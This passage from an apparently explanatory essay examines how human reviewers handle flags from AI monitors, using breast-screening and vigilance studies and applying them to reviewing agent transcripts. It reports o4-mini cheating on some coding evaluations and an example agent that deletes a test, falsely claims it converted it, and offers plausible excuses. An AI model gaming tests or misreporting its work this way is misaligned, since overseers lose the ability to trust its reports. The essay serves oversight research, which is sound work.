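In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and an arbitration process settles disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with Google's AI tool for past screenings of 45,602 women. Pairs drawn from 22 readers arbitrated the cases that needed it. The women's records showed who had developed cancer by the next screening round, three years later.

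| | Flagged by the first reader or the AI | Still flagged after arbitration | Share of flags kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 99.1% | 92.3% | 93% |
| Cancers that caused symptoms before the next round | 32.4% | 8.8% | 27% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 34.0% | 8.1% | 24% |
| Women without cancer | 11.8% | 3.2% | 27% |

For the two groups of later cancers, the arbitrators kept about the same share of flags as they did for women without cancer, so deleting flags at random would have worked just as well on those cases. The AI had detected some cancers years early, but arbitration removed most of that advantage. Overall, the process with AI still performed no worse than two human readers and needed an estimated 40% less reading time.

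Poor localization explains part of the loss. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, and the cancer's location was recorded for 84 of them. In 36 of the 84, the AI had marked the wrong place. Arbitrators who looked there had good reason to reject the mark, although the woman did have cancer. In 24 others, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still rejected the mark. Some of these early cancers may have been too faint for anyone to confirm by eye.

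### Rare problems

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workflow over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers during normal work than in that session.

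A stricter threshold is the likely reason. Under the cost rule in the previous section, the threshold should also get stricter as the base rate falls, so some of this caution is rational if the harm from each miss and each false alarm stays the same. This caution becomes harmful when a miss would do so much damage that the reviewer should stay alert even though problems are rare.

For a reviewer who reads only marked passages, the relevant base rate is the monitor's precision. At 500 marks a day, 22 of the marks from monitor B in the previous section were correct, or about 4%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 46 were correct and about 5,100 were false, so precision was 0.9%. If reviewers confirm 90% of the correct marks in the shorter queue, they find 20 problems. With enough staff to read the longer queue, they would find fewer than 20 if they confirmed less than 43% of its correct marks. Lowering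 the monitor's threshold can therefore reduce the number of problems people find, even when they have time to read every mark.

Reader studies usually avoid this effect by including many abnormal cases. In the Keio study, 30% of the X-rays were abnormal, and in the study by You and colleagues, 67% were. Their readers may have accepted more correct marks than they would in a clinic where cancer appears in fewer than 1% of images.

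### Long watches

People who watch for rare events also tend to detect fewer of them over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *Beyond detection rate* (2025), Skinner and Giesbrecht argue that researchers have too often treated this decline as a failure of attention. It could also come from a stricter threshold, alone or together with lower discriminability, as with the factory inspectors in the second section.

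False alarms can help show whether a drop in hit rate comes from a change in the reviewer's criterion (c) or sensitivity (d'), but there may be too few of them to tell. Suppose a reviewer starts the day with an 80% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and the hit rate later falls to 60%. If only c has changed, the false-alarm rate should fall to about 0.2%, or 0.4 expected false alarms in 200 sound passages. If only d' has changed, the rate should rise to about 4%, or 8 expected false alarms in the same 200 passages.

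A third possibility is that the reviewer still requires the same absolute amount of evidence, but flawed passages no longer stand out as clearly. The false-alarm rate would then stay at 1%, giving about two false alarms. This is harder to detect because an evaluator could not reliably distinguish two false alarms from the 0.4 expected with a stricter threshold.

Skinner and Giesbrecht propose a task in which people watch a stream of images, most shown for 0.8 seconds, and respond when one stays for about 1.1 seconds. Performance drops within three minutes, so researchers could repeat the test many times in one session. They would also need to encourage more false alarms, for example by changing the instructions or rewards. The paper reports no test of this version.

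A monitor's review queue may be easier to study because it contains many stray marks. If reviewers wrongly accepted 10% of B's 478 daily stray marks, they would produce about 48 false alarms a day. An operator who knew which marks were correct could compare reviewers' decisions early and late in a shift. Shorter shifts or breaks might help if discriminability had fallen, while feedback on missed problems might help if the reviewers' threshold had become too strict.

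### Human checks at CAISI

In CAISI's search for cheating in agent evaluations, described in the first section, people check what the models flag. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewer models that flag anything suspicious, such as every internet search. People then use the errors they find to refine the rubric. CAISI also stores their labels to test later versions, and looks for unclear rules in cases where the models disagree.

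A low flagging threshold makes sense when humans check only flagged transcripts, because they can remove false alarms but can't recover misses. Human reviewers validated every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported, including five among o4-mini's attempts at 498 coding tasks. CAISI acknowledges that the flagging tool could have missed others.

To find such misses, people have to read unflagged transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and elsewhere, recommends reviewing a sample of them. The sample has to be large when problems are rare, as the previous section showed, and by CAISI's count even o4-mini cheated successfully on only about 1% of the coding tasks.

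Dubois and colleagues also recommend hiding the model's output from people who create the reference labels. Otherwise a monitor's marks could influence the labels used to score it, and its measured LLF would be too high. Government AI safety institutes hid the output from labellers in the joint tests described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), after feedback from an earlier round. Reviewers in daily use need to see the marks, so an operator needs separate procedures for labelling and routine review.

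### People checking AI-written text

The closest experiments on text mostly test how people respond to AI advice about a passage they already know they must check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether individual AI-written sentences were accurate, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was low.

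Without help, people were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI judged correctly and 61.5% of those it judged wrongly. Search results and quoted evidence raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%, although the second increase was not significant. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. The results don't show whether people's thresholds moved, because accuracy combines errors on true sentences with errors on false ones.

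The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer helped raters on the low-confidence sentences, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

Other experiments also suggest that explanations can be riskier than evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI answers against retrieved passages worked faster than those who had the full source, and the quality of their work was comparable. People who saw an AI explanation also worked quickly, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested highlighted phrases, which are closer to a monitor's marks, in judgements about tutoring. Participants who saw wrong AI suggestions made those errors more often than people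 working without AI. Written reasoning significantly affected this over-reliance. Highlighting had no significant effect, though a small one remains possible.

There may also be few AI errors that people can correct. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions, some of which required detecting deception. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. On items where the AI had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain was statistically uncertain. The participants were not specialists, so expert reviewers might correct more of the AI's errors.

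### How far the imaging evidence carries over

The two-stage calculation applies to any monitor and reviewer, but the effects may not be the same size as in radiology. A radiologist can search a whole image in under a minute, while an agent transcript can take hours to read. Most reviewers of AI output will therefore see little unmarked text, so the monitor's LLF will limit what they can find more than it does in radiology.

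A radiologist can often assess a marked area from the image itself, but a reviewer of an agent's work may need to look beyond the marked text. In the first section's example, message 38 contains a claim that the agent converted the tests, and the reviewer has to find the deleted test elsewhere to know that the claim is false. A mark that links both messages would probably raise the share of correct marks that reviewers confirm. Reviewers can sometimes settle the question by running the code, though, which a radiologist can't do with a shadow on an X-ray.

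The text under review can also influence the reviewer. For example, an agent may have written a plausible explanation of why it deleted a file. Lesions in medical images come with no such explanation, so imaging studies can't show how people respond when a monitor's mark conflicts with the agent's explanation.

To test the effect of marks directly, evaluators could give reviewers whole transcripts with and without marks, in random order, and ask them to mark and rate every problem they find. Some transcripts would contain problems that the monitor missed, and others would have only stray marks. Evaluators could then calculate the reviewers' wAFROC area in each condition, along with the shares of correct marks, stray marks and unmarked problems that reviewers report. Problems would also have to be as rare as in real use, so the test would require a lot of reviewing. At a precision of 4%, for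 example, reviewers would have to read about 2,500 marks to encounter 100 correct ones.
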